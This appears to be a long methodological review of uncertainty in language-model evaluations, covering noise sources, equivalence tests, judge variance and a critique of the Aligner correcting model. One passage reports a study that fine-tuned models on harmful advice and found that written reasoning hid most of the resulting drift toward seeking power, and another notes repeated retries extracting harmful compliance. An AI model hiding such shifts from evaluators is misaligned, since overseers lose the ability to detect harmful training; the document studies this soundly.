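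Some public leaderboards have the same weakness. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests AI agents on 89 computer tasks, and its published confidence intervals account only for variation between repeated runs of those tasks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) recalculates the intervals to include uncertainty from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents. The published intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other, but after the recalculation they overlap for all 16.

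### Why a lower temperature is a poor remedy

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always takes the most probable next word. Lowering the temperature reduces prediction noise without requiring extra answers, but it can increase data noise by as much. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, Wang found that total noise was similar at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but prediction noise was the larger part at 0.8 and data noise was the larger part at 0.2.

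When a single model's answers are scored as right or wrong, the total variance depends only on the model's average accuracy. If a lower temperature leaves that accuracy unchanged, any fall in prediction variance means an equal rise in data variance.

Suppose one version of a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51% of the time and another version 49% of the time. At temperature zero, the first is always right and the second always wrong, so a gap of 2 percentage points is measured as a gap of 100. Asking again gives the same answers, so averaging can't correct the error.

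Changing the temperature can also change the average score, and the result may not apply to the setting people use. As NAAIMES notes, outputs can vary even at temperature zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, ran an unmodified model at temperature zero on two computers, and the outputs diverged after a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). The computers had added the same numbers in different orders, which changed the rounding.

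### When the average is the wrong measure

Averaging the scores of many answers to each question estimates how often a model succeeds on one try. Wang recommends this for most controlled experiments but describes cases in which another measure is more useful. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time on every question has a much lower average than one that is right 90% of the time, but if users take the most common of many answers, both will be right almost every time.

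In another of Wang's examples, one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a second always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average, 50% against 10%, but if software can check the answers, the first can eventually solve every problem through repeated attempts. The same applies to refusals. A model that complies with any harmful request 10% of the time complies less often on average than one that always complies with half of them and refuses the rest, but an attacker who keeps trying can get the first model to comply with every request and the second with only half.

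With enough answers, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if it is consistent across questions, so researchers also need to decide how large a difference must be to matter.

### Noise in alignment labels

Wang's measurements all come from tests with right and wrong answers, not from alignment ratings, and Wang says the findings have yet to be tested on other kinds of evaluation. In an alignment test, the scorer's reading of a reply also adds noise, and scores may bunch near the top of the scale. The study also does not correct for clustered questions.

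In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) deliberately made two open models worse by fine-tuning them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. Each training set had 6,000 examples, and the harmful share ranged from 0% to 100% across sets. The main test used 30 questions about self-interest, each paraphrased several ways, to see whether a model would decline power or resources beyond what its task needed. Another language model labelled each reply as aligned or not.

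In six comparisons, the models' randomness, or prediction noise, accounted for 73–96% of the variability between paired replies. Inconsistent labelling accounted for 2–16%, and real differences that varied between questions accounted for the remaining 0–25%. Prediction noise was the largest source here too, but this evidence comes from two small models with yes-or-no labels.

Kaplan recommends adding questions rather than improving the scorer. The paraphrases of each question form a cluster, and this clustering increased the variance of some comparisons up to threefold. Sampling more answers to the same 30 questions would not remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions.

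### Comparing a model with itself

To check the error bars, Kaplan had every version of each model answer the whole test twice and compared the two sets of answers. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% confidence intervals should exclude zero by chance. If many more do, the intervals are too narrow or something in the procedure is creating false differences.

We would expect 2 of every 40 intervals to exclude zero by chance alone. The actual count was 2 of 40 for the self-interest questions, 1 of 40 for questions about accepting human oversight, and none of 40 for harmful requests. The total was 3 of 120, compared with an expected 6, so there is no sign that the intervals understate this kind of noise.

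However, comparing a model with itself can validate only the estimate of prediction noise, not the allowance for a different choice of questions. The model has the same chance of success on a given question each time, so data noise cancels out completely. The comparison also misses the effect of anything that stays the same in both runs, such as the server. When Kaplan tested the unmodified Qwen model again on a different server, its aligned rate was 2.8 points lower, with an interval from −5.6 to −0.3.

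Kaplan's earlier study of output quality used a second control to test the software. This control generated answers with a method that speeds up a model but, in theory, leaves the probability of every output unchanged. Any difference in quality would indicate a defect in the software, and the control exposed two during development.

### Claims that nothing changed

A change can have an effect even when the result is not significant. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval and claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, one at each end of the margin, each with a 5% error rate.

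Kaplan's study of output quality set its equivalence margin at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale before the run. Storing a model's weights with 4 bits per number instead of 16 left quality equivalent by this standard over 220 prompts, but using 3 bits did not.

The study of harmful advice did not fix its margins in advance. Kaplan instead reports, after the fact, the largest change that each result leaves open. None of these changes in the aligned rate on self-interest was significant:

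| Comparison | Change (points) | 90% confidence interval | Largest change left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% harmful advice against 0% | −1.2 | −2.9 to +0.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% harmful advice against 0% | −4.7 | −9.2 to +0.3 | 9.2 |
| Llama: correct advice against no fine-tuning | −2.2 | −8.6 to +4.2 | 8.6 |

Only the first row is good evidence of little change, and its bound is somewhat optimistic because the two versions ran on different servers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" and distinguishes them from declarations of equivalence, which need a margin chosen beforehand so that researchers can't pick one their data happen to satisfy.

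Researchers rarely state a margin in advance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one stored in less memory, performed as well as the original. None had stated a numerical margin in advance. Singh calculates that showing equivalence within 2 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, takes about 2,164 questions if the two models differ on 14% of them. Singh's formula is meant to give 80% power but gives only 60% when the true difference is zero, because the confidence interval can extend past the margin at either end. Reaching 80% power in that case takes about 3,000 questions.

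Even a sound equivalence result applies only to the configuration tested. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this feature on and off. Llama has no separate reasoning phase. The table shows how many points each model's aligned rate on self-interest changed relative to a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
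|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off it was 30 points worse. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. The model's internal activity had also moved most of the way towards that of the version trained entirely on harmful advice. The narrow interval with reasoning on correctly described the model's answers in that mode, but a developer would have been wrong to take it as evidence that training had done no harm.

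Kaplan suggests that the training may have affected direct answers most because its examples contained no reasoning, or that reasoning restores the effect of the original safety training. The experiments do not show which explanation is right. Kaplan recommends testing such models both with and without reasoning.

### Uncertainty from the judge and the prompt

Sampling more answers to each question doesn't measure how much the result would change with another judge model or a differently worded prompt. Messing finds that standard errors that ignore these choices were 53–70% too small in tests of safety and political ideology, revised from 40–60% in the April 2026 version of the paper. The corrected standard errors are roughly two to three times as large because they include variation between judge models, variation between prompt wordings and the interactions among these factors.

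With a single AI judge, more data can make a confidence interval less likely to contain the value it is meant to estimate. Messing used three AI judges and five prompt wordings to score 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The goal was to estimate the average over all the judges and wordings. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained that average reasonably often, but with 2,000 they contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed the interval around that one judge's average. Averaging over several judges usually reduced the uncertainty more than any other single change.

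These findings are compatible with the small share of noise that Kaplan attributes to the scorer. Kaplan had one model label the same 600 replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels matched. This shows that one scorer is consistent, while Messing measures what happens when the scorer changes.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they affect both versions equally. They do not cancel if training gives a model a style that one judge rates especially highly, and Messing's method does not yet capture such interactions between model and judge. Kaplan had a second judge, from a different developer, rate the replies from the main experiments. Its ratings showed every drop on the self-interest questions that the original judge's ratings had linked to harmful training, so a quirk of one judge is unlikely to explain those results.

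## One correcting model applied to eleven language models

Aligner, a correcting model that Ji and colleagues published in 2024, was an early attempt to build a single component that improves the answers of any language model. Developers have long since replaced the 11 models it was tested on, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, but the results are still useful because Ji and colleagues reported wins, ties and losses for each model. Those counts are enough to calculate the uncertainty they left out and to check how far the improvement carried over.

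### Learning to edit an answer

The training data consist of about 50,000 triples, each with a question, an original answer and a corrected answer. The roughly 27,000 questions came from public collections, and eight open models wrote the original answers. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27% and Llama2-70B-Chat 7%. GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat were instructed to remove harmful content with as few changes as possible and to leave harmless answers alone. The remaining 23% may be answers that needed no correction.

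For each triple, Aligner's training reduces this loss:

loss = −log P(corrected answer, given the question and the original answer)

The loss falls as Aligner makes the corrected answer more probable. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss but leaves the original answer out of the input, so the training code differs only in the text given to the model.

This training can improve the combined output of the two models. Suppose an upstream model gives answer A to a question 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. Aligner turns A into the wanted answer 60% of the time, and B 20% of the time. Together, the two models produce the wanted answer 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48% of the time. If the training triple contains A, training is meant to raise the 60%. Doing so also raises the minimum for the total, because the total is always at least the part that comes from A, here 0.7 × 0.6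 = 42%.

For a new upstream model, the guarantee can be nearly useless. If that model writes A only 1% of the time, the guaranteed minimum is 0.6%. It is therefore mathematically possible for Aligner to work with any model, but only experiments can show whether it does.

Ji and colleagues first trained Aligner to copy the original answer, then trained it on corrections. They compared different sizes of this warm-up and found that 10,000 examples worked best. However, some figures in an earlier version of the paper are hard to reconcile. When Aligner corrected Alpaca-7B's answers to harmful questions, a warm-up of 1,000 examples beat no warm-up by 72 points on harmlessness, 5,000 beat 1,000 by 70, and 10,000 beat 5,000 by 68. But 10,000 beat no warm-up by only 67 points, when three successive improvements should normally add up to more than any one of them.

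Ji and colleagues found a direction in the trained Aligner's internal activity that controls how much it edits. Strengthening or weakening activity along that direction moved the output steadily between a plain copy and a heavy revision. They also found that the early layers determine how much to change and the later layers make the edit. A corrector that adjusts to the quality of each answer has a better chance of improving an unfamiliar model's answers than one that always rewrites.

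Attaching Aligner to a new upstream model requires no retraining. It adds a second model to run and makes the wait longer, because Aligner needs the complete first answer before it can start.

### What the results table shows

Ji and colleagues trained Aligners with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and tested each on all 11 upstream models with five datasets. The tests used 700 questions each from BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, which contain mostly harmful or risky requests. The other three datasets cover empathetic conversation, summaries of dialogues and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). GPT-4 compared each corrected answer with the original, judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately on the two safety datasets.

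These are Aligner-7B's results for eight of the models, in per cent:

| Upstream model | BeaverTails: helpful | HarmfulQA: helpful | BeaverTails: harmless | HarmfulQA: harmless | TruthfulQA | Dialogue summaries | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +18.6 | +16.3 | +25.8 | +28.0 | −1.2 | +6.2 | +27.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | +9.3 | +8.4 | +9.3 | +7.0 | 0.0 | +6.8 | +25.6 |
| Claude 2 | +58.4 | +69.4 | +30.3 | +42.1 | +2.0 | +10.4 | +90.4 |
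| Beaver-7B | +21.9 | +8.9 | +12.0 | +6.0 | +10.3 | +83.5 | +98.3 |
| Alpaca-7B | +34.9 | +38.2 | +47.0 | +70.7 | +11.8 | +78.7 | +99.4 |
| Vicuna-33B | +51.0 | −1.0 | +55.9 | +33.6 | +3.2 | +58.5 | +89.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | +19.9 | −5.7 | +7.4 | +22.1 | +1.5 | +98.8 | +95.6 |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | +5.2 | −6.6 | +2.4 | +4.1 | +9.1 | +70.1 | +95.0 |
| **Average of all 11** | +27.6 | +16.1 | +21.2 | +26.4 | +4.0 | +55.2 | +82.5 |

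Ji and colleagues call these figures percentage improvements, but they are net win rates, the share of comparisons the corrected answer won minus the share it lost. For GPT-4's helpfulness on HarmfulQA, the judge preferred the corrected answer 343 times and the original 229 times, and called 128 pairs equal. This gives a net win rate of +16.3%, which doesn't measure how much more helpful the answers became. Without ties, a net win rate of +16% would mean 58 wins and 42 losses in every 100 comparisons. A user would therefore often have been better off with the original answer, even though the corrected answer won more often.

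Across the three sizes of Aligner, only 6 of the 231 results are negative. Three are GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, all close to zero. The other three are Aligner-7B's results for helpfulness on HarmfulQA with Vicuna-33B, Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-70B-Chat. On the same measure, Claude 2 gained 69.4% with Aligner-7B, 76 points more than the lowest of those three.

The formula for the standard error of a net win rate shows how much of this could be chance:

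| Aligner-7B's result | Wins | Ties | Losses | Net win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2, HarmfulQA, helpful | 591 | 4 | 105 | +69.4% | +64.1% to +74.7% |
| GPT-4, HarmfulQA, helpful | 343 | 128 | 229 | +16.3% | +9.7% to +22.9% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat, HarmfulQA, helpful | 256 | 141 | 302 | −6.6% | −13.2% to 0.0% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat, BeaverTails, harmless | 38 | 639 | 21 | +2.4% | +0.3% to +4.6% |

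The loss for Llama2-70B-Chat is not quite significant, with a p-value slightly above 5%. The much smaller gain in the last row is significant because the judge rated more than 90% of those pairs equal. None of the intervals is nearly wide enough to account for the gap between Llama2-70B-Chat and Claude 2. But the intervals assume that the questions are independent, and they would be wider if results varied between the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails or the themes in HarmfulQA.

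Ji and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the upstream models fail. The commercial models of the time often gave only a refusal to a risky question, and Aligner could add an explanation or a safer suggestion. Llama2-70B-Chat already gave fuller answers, so Aligner had less to improve and could correct only particular sentences. That explains a gain near zero, but not why the judge more often preferred the original answer.

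The intervals also apply to one trained copy of Aligner. In the earlier version of the paper, Ji and colleagues trained Aligner-7B on four different amounts of data. Its helpfulness results on HarmfulQA were:

| Training triples | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | +13.2% | +60.9% | −22.8% |
| 30,000 | +10.4% | +25.3% | −20.6% |
| 40,000 | +13.7% | +58.0% | −11.0% |
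| 50,000 | +16.3% | +69.4% | −6.6% |

Claude 2's gain fell by more than half between the first two rows and then recovered, a swing several times wider than its confidence interval. More data reduced the losses for Llama2-70B-Chat. The effect of Aligner's size was less predictable. On the same measure for Llama2-70B-Chat, the 2-billion-parameter Aligner gained 21.3%, more than the 13-billion-parameter one (6.3%) or a 70-billion-parameter one from the earlier version (17.0%). The smallest Aligner was built on a different base model, Gemma, which may be part of the reason. Evidence that one copy of Aligner works on a model is therefore weak evidence about how another copy made with the same recipe would perform.

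### Two averages from one table

Ji and colleagues give Aligner-7B's average improvement in helpfulness as 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results section. The first figure matches the mean of the empathy and dialogue columns in the table above, and the second matches the mean of the two safety-set columns for helpfulness. The mean of all four columns is about 45%.

The harmlessness figure of 23.8% has no such problem, since it is the mean of the only two harmlessness columns. (Ji and colleagues' abstract in the conference proceedings has 22.8%, probably a misprint.)

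The dialogue average of 55% also combines models with very different gains. The eight open models gained 73% on average, and the three commercial ones gained 8%. The combined figure would have been little help to a developer who wanted to improve a commercial model's summaries.

The empathy column raises a more serious doubt. In the earlier version of the paper, Ji and colleagues trained Aligner further on about 4,300 examples from the same collection of conversations as the empathy test. They then compared the further-trained model with the original Aligner-7B on about 1,350 test conversations. The last column below repeats the results from the final paper.

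| Upstream model | Original Aligner-7B | With extra empathy training | Final paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −10.1% | +51.3% | +27.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | −0.2% | +95.2% | +99.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | +18.2% | +69.0% | +95.4% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | −17.9% | +35.9% | +95.0% |

The final results are closer to those of the specially trained version for all four models. Ji and colleagues do not say whether the model behind the final column had this extra training. The tests may also have changed between versions, since neither earlier column matches the final one. But if the final model did have the extra training, the 68.9% partly measures practice on the tested task, and the original Aligner's gains did not extend to empathy.

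The extra training also affected helpfulness, and the effect varied widely between models. Ji and colleagues put the average loss of helpfulness at under 1%, but with the 7-billion-parameter version of the correcting model, the helpfulness result rose by 27 points for Alpaca-7B and fell by 17 points for Llama2-70B-Chat.

### How many of the eleven models were new

Transfer to new models can be tested only on models that played no part in training. Six of the eleven had supplied original answers for the training triples (Alpaca-7B, the three Vicuna models and the two smaller Llama2-Chat models), and two had written corrections (GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat). Only the results for GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Beaver-7B can therefore test transfer.

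The next table averages Aligner-7B's results on the two safety sets for each group, with Claude 2 on its own line because its gains are much larger.

| Upstream models | Part in the training data | Helpful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Vicuna (three), Llama2-7B-Chat and Llama2-13B-Chat | Wrote original answers | +22.6% | +29.7% |
| GPT-4 and Llama2-70B-Chat | Wrote corrections | +8.4% | +15.1% |
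| GPT-3.5 and Beaver-7B | None | +12.1% | +8.6% |
| Claude 2 | None | +63.9% | +36.2% |

The gains carried over to the three new models. Each model has four results on the safety sets, and all twelve are positive, with 95% confidence intervals that exclude zero. But the gains for GPT-3.5 and Beaver-7B are roughly half as large in helpfulness, and less than a third as large in harmlessness, as those for the models whose answers Aligner was trained on. Training on a model's answers may not explain all of that difference. For example, Beaver-7B had already had safety training, while Alpaca-7B had none and so gave far more harmful answers for Aligner to correct.

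Two of the three new models also had ties to the old ones. Beaver-7B is a further-trained version of Alpaca-7B, and GPT-3.5 comes from the same developer as GPT-4, which wrote many of the corrections. Claude 2, the only one without such a tie, gained the most. This is encouraging, but one model is weak evidence for a claim meant to hold for any model.

The tasks overlap too, because some of the training questions came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the research group that also made BeaverTails. HarmfulQA comes from other researchers and is probably the more independent test. All three of Aligner-7B's negative results for helpfulness were on HarmfulQA.

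### The same model as teacher and judge

GPT-4 wrote 43% of the corrections and also judged which answers were better. If GPT-4 favours its own style of wording, it will also favour the output of a model trained to imitate that style. This bias does not cancel in a before-and-after comparison, because only the corrected answers imitate GPT-4's style.

The instructions to the judge also discouraged ties. GPT-4 had to "make as many determinations as possible that they are not equal". If a judge picks at random between equally good answers, the net win rate stays the same on average but becomes less precise. If the judge favours some feature of the corrected answers, such as their length, it counts pairs that should be ties as wins for those answers. In the comparison where Claude 2 gained most, GPT-4 called only 4 of 700 pairs equal. GPT-4 was also told to watch for wordy and repetitive answers,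 but length may still have influenced its judgments.

Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair and explain its reasoning, and human annotators then verified the verdicts. Quality inspectors reviewed samples of 100 to 500 judgements. The inspectors agreed with the research team 85% of the time and with the annotators 82%. The annotators agreed with the research team 80% of the time.

These rates measure agreement among the annotators, so they don't show how often the annotators agreed with GPT-4. The annotators had also seen GPT-4's verdict and reasons, which makes them more likely to accept the verdict than if they had judged the two answers blind. Blind ratings by people, or a judge model from a developer that had no part in the training data, would have been a stronger check.

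### Asking a model to correct itself

A separate corrector may be unnecessary if a model can improve its own answers on request. Ji and colleagues tested two ways of asking. In the first, the model revised its answer using a prompt from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles, but the test left out that method's training. In the second, the model criticised its answer before revising it. All figures are net win rates against the original answers.

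| Upstream model | Measure | Revision | Criticism, then revision | Aligner-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpful | +20.0% | **+26.6%** | +17.5% |
| GPT-4 | Harmless | +9.7% | +15.3% | **+26.9%** |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpful | +20.0% | +30.1% | **+36.6%** |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmless | +24.1% | +14.4% | **+58.9%** |
| Beaver-7B | Helpful | +5.0% | +12.8% | **+15.4%** |
| Beaver-7B | Harmless | +7.7% | −11.6% | **+9.0%** |
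| Llama2-13B-Chat | Helpful | −0.5% | +15.0% | **+17.8%** |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | Harmless | **+27.4%** | +11.1% | +19.5% |

Aligner has the highest figure in six of the eight rows. Some of its leads are small, such as 9.0% against 7.7% for Beaver-7B. The comparison is also indirect, since each method's answers were compared with the original answers and not with those of the other methods.

The earlier version has results for the simple revision prompt on all 11 models, and they are less favourable to Aligner. Revision did better than Aligner on helpfulness for GPT-4, Vicuna-33B and Llama2-70B-Chat, and on harmlessness for all three Llama2-Chat models. Llama2-70B-Chat became 48.5% more helpful when it revised its own answers, but 0.7% less helpful with Aligner-7B. Ji and colleagues say that revision depends on how well a model follows instructions. Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, became 20%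 less helpful when it revised its own answers, while Aligner made it 36.5% more helpful.

This matters for newer models, which follow instructions far better than any of the 11. A small separate corrector was most useful where the upstream model was weak or gave curt refusals. As models improve, the relevant comparison is between the corrector's answers and the models' own revisions. Ji and colleagues also found further gains when Aligner corrected answers that a model had already revised.

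Ji and colleagues also compared Aligner with ordinary fine-tuning, using Alpaca-7B and the same 50,000 triples. Alpaca-7B's answers, once corrected by Aligner, had a net win rate of +23.1% for helpfulness against a version with supervised fine-tuning, but only +0.4% for harmlessness. Against a version trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate model to predict people's choices, the figures were +49.1% and +0.1%. Aligner's advantage over both methods was therefore in helpfulness. Since Alpaca-7B had supplied some of the original answers, this comparison doesn't test Aligner on unfamiliar models.

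### Later correction models

Welleck and colleagues moved correctors from one model to another before Ji and colleagues did. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) reports that Welleck's group trained correctors for three tasks: writing programs that solve mathematics problems, writing sentences that contain required words, and making text less toxic. A trained corrector could also work on a larger model about as well as a new corrector trained for that model. Comparing the two correctors is more informative than a win rate against uncorrected answers, because it measures how much performance is lost in the transfer.

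A separate project with nearly the same name, *Aligners* (2024), trained its correctors entirely on synthetic data from a prompted language model. It used a different corrector for each goal and classifiers, called inspectors, to help choose among them. It too reports consistent improvements across various models, including some that already had alignment training.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji and colleagues, 2025), the direct successor to Aligner, is less useful as a test of transfer. The larger, upstream model writes a sentence, a small corrector copies or rewrites it, and the upstream model continues from the corrected text. The upstream model therefore contributes more to the final answer, and an early correction can improve the rest of what it writes.

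With this method, a corrector of 2 billion parameters made Llama2-70B-Chat up to 41.2% more helpful and 36.0% more harmless, again as judged by GPT-4. These are the highest values across different numbers of correction rounds, and choosing the best round on the test questions biases them upwards (the winner's curse). Helpfulness eventually declined with further rounds because the answers grew too long, so a developer would have to choose the number of rounds in advance, using other questions. In the results section, Lou and colleagues give a maximum of 76.1% for helpfulness, so there are again two headline figures for one measure.

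All the upstream models tested here (Llama2-70B-Chat and two Llama 3 models) had also supplied answers for the training data, so the experiments can show that sentence-by-sentence correction works for familiar models, but not that it works for new ones. In mathematics, a corrector with 8 billion parameters raised the accuracy of Llama3-70B-Instruct by 3.5%, and one with 70 billion parameters raised it by 3.6% after 15 rounds. The size of the corrector made little difference there, which fits the idea that accuracy depends mostly on the upstream model.

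*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes Aligner's basic design on two grounds. Waiting for a complete answer delays the first word the user sees, and the corrector may fail when that answer is unlike those in its training data. The paper instead proposes a small module that adjusts the larger model's output probabilities without first reading a finished answer. The second objection plausibly explains how transfer could fail, but Ji and colleagues' results support it only in part. Gains were smaller for GPT-3.5 and Beaver-7B than for most of the familiar models, while Claude 2, the least related of the three, gained more in helpfulness than any of the familiar models.

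By 2026, general models could do this kind of editing without special training. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) used a prompted Gemini model to rewrite harmful medical advice before another model trained on it. On a 0 to 100 scale for bad advice, the average fell from 81.0 to 1.7, and only 0.8% of the rewrites still scored above 50. A GPT model did the judging for the 0.8% figure, so the editor and the judge came from different developers. But this method corrects training data, so any benefit has to survive a new training run in every model that learns from it, and a good score for the rewritten text isn't enough to show that it does.

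## Plots and side-by-side examples of corrected outputs

Researchers who use a corrector to revise a model's answers often publish plots of the scores before and after correction, along with a few pairs of original and corrected answers. These plots and examples can show how the corrector changes an answer, which a win rate can't, but they can also hide the answers that got worse.

### Aligner's scores before and after correction

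Ji and colleagues plot the helpfulness and harmlessness of answers before and after correction. One panel covers Aligner's training data, where the corrected answers score higher on both measures. The others show what Aligner-7B did to three upstream models' answers to test questions. Ji and colleagues read them as follows:

- GPT-4 had a group of answers that scored low on both measures because it refused to answer. Aligner improved these by adding information.
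- Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, improved greatly on both measures.
- Llama2-70B-Chat was already safer on average than the corrected answers in the training data. Its harmlessness held steady, while its scores shifted to the right, which means that helpfulness rose.

The plot for Llama2-70B-Chat is hard to reconcile with the win rates. When Aligner-7B corrects this model's answers, its net win rate on helpfulness averages slightly below zero across BeaverTails and HarmfulQA. Ji and colleagues don't explain how they produced the plotted scores, so the two results may rely on different scoring methods. But both could be correct even with identical scoring, because a plot of two distributions doesn't show which corrected answer belongs to which original.

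Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4 before correction, and the corrected answers score 2, 3, 4 and 5. Many different corrections would fit, including these:

| Original score | Correction A | Correction B | Correction C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Average change** | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Net win rate** | +100% | +25% | 0% |

Corrections A, B and C all produce the same before-and-after plot. A raises every answer's score by one point, while B makes the best answer worse. C makes two answers better and two worse, so its net win rate is zero, but its gains are larger than its losses. Something similar may have happened with Llama2-70B-Chat.

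The plots still support some conclusions about individual answers. No corrected answer in the example scores 1, so the answer that scored 1 before correction must have improved. Similarly, if fewer of GPT-4's answers score low on both measures after correction, some of those low-scoring answers must have improved on at least one measure. The plot can't show how much they improved, or how many good answers got worse.

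Average lengths fit the explanation about refusals. GPT-4's answers grew from about 80 to 128 units (Ji and colleagues don't say whether these are words or tokens) and Claude 2's from 26 to 90, while Llama2-70B-Chat's shrank from 286 to 210. But averages also discard the pairing between original and corrected answers. Alpaca-7B's average length stayed at about 66, even though the judge rated at least 70% of its HarmfulQA answers less harmful after Aligner corrected them.

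### Plots that keep each pair together

A scatter plot can show every pair, with the original score on the horizontal axis and the corrected score on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks equal scores, so answers above it improved and answers below it got worse. Correction A's four points would lie one unit above the diagonal, and Correction B's points would slope downward across it. The plot shows whether a corrector mainly helps bad answers and whether it damages good ones. For right-or-wrong scores, a two-by-two table of counts, like the one for the honesty benchmark above, works better because every point on a scatter plot would land on one of four corners.

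A histogram of the differences shows how many answers changed by each amount. Readers can see what share got worse, and whether the average gain comes from many small improvements or a few large ones. They can't see the original scores, since a fall from 5 to 4 looks the same as a fall from 2 to 1.

Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015), in *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, show how much a plot of differences can add to a bar graph. They constructed three small sets of paired data whose averages and standard errors differed by less than 0.3 units, so one bar graph could represent all three. In the first set every subject's value rose, and in the second the values didn't change consistently. The third seemed to contain some subjects who responded and some who didn't. A corrector that expands refusals and copies everything else would produce the same pattern as the third set, and a developer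 would want to know that before using it on a model that rarely refuses.

Lines joining each original score to its corrected score show both the starting point and the change. They work well for a dozen answers, but *EZ-Pair graph* warns that overlapping lines become indistinguishable even at moderate sample sizes. *From Static to Interactive*, a follow-up to Weissgerber and colleagues' paper, gives a similar warning. For each of Aligner's 700-question safety tests, researchers could draw lines for a random sample of 30 questions and use a histogram for all 700.

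Wang compares many models at once with a heatmap whose colours show how often each model gets each question right. Each row is a question, from easiest to hardest, and each column is a model, placed by its overall accuracy. Models with similar accuracy have similar columns, which is why pairing removes so much noise. The MATH500 heatmap, with about 1,000 answers per cell, shows that weak models occasionally solve most of the problems they usually fail.

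The same grid could display a correction study, with each upstream model's columns before and after correction side by side. A question that changed colour for most models would suggest a consistent effect. With only one answer per cell, as in Wang's heatmap for SWE-bench Verified, a single colour change may just be prediction noise.

Wang also plots the score difference between two models against its paired standard error, with one point for each pair of models. Every significance threshold is a straight line on this plot, because significance depends on the ratio of the two. Wang uses the plot to compare models whose training differed only in the random seed. If the seed made no difference, about 5% of the pairs would fall beyond the 5% line. On the NQ benchmark, more than 5% did, so retraining with a new seed sometimes changed the score by more than test noise could explain. On HellaSwag,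 fewer than 5% of the pairs fell beyond the line.

### Error bars on two separate averages

Many papers show a before-and-after result as two bars, each with its own error bar. For the invented honesty benchmark with 100 questions, the bars would be at 60% and 70%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 50–70% and 61–79%. The paired interval for the gain excludes zero, but a reader who has only the bars might see the overlapping intervals and conclude that the gain could easily be chance.

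The error bars on the two averages don't depend on how the answers pair up. They would be the same if training had improved 30 answers and worsened 20, but the paired interval would then run from about −4 to 24 points.

Schütz and Gegenfurtner (2025), in *Within-subject confidence intervals for pairwise differences in scatter plots*, demonstrate this with 30 pairs of numbers. Shuffling one half of the pairs left both separate error bars unchanged, but the p-value for the difference rose from 2.6% to 20.6%. They propose adding a third error bar to the scatter plot, at right angles to the diagonal line of equality and centred on the average point. This bar shows the confidence interval for the paired difference, so the difference is significant if the bar doesn't touch the diagonal. Horizontal and vertical bars can still show the uncertainty in each average. Both axes should have the same scale.

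Schütz and Gegenfurtner also tested how 72 scientists, most of them psychologists, read such plots. For each plot, the scientists said whether the paired difference was significant or that they couldn't tell. When a conventional plot had only separate error bars, they gave a definite answer 68% of the time, and only 48% of those answers were right. With an error bar for the paired difference, 84% were right. The lines joining the pairs in the conventional plots evidently weren't enough to prevent the mistake. Schütz and Gegenfurtner chose data that would expose such confusions, so the error rate may be lower for ordinary plots.

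Better graph designs can also make changes easier to find. Witt (2019), in *Introducing hat graphs*, found that people identified the largest change from a baseline nearly 40% faster with a redesigned bar graph than with an ordinary one. But this graph also compares averages, so it too can hide individual answers that got worse.

### Choosing which answers to show

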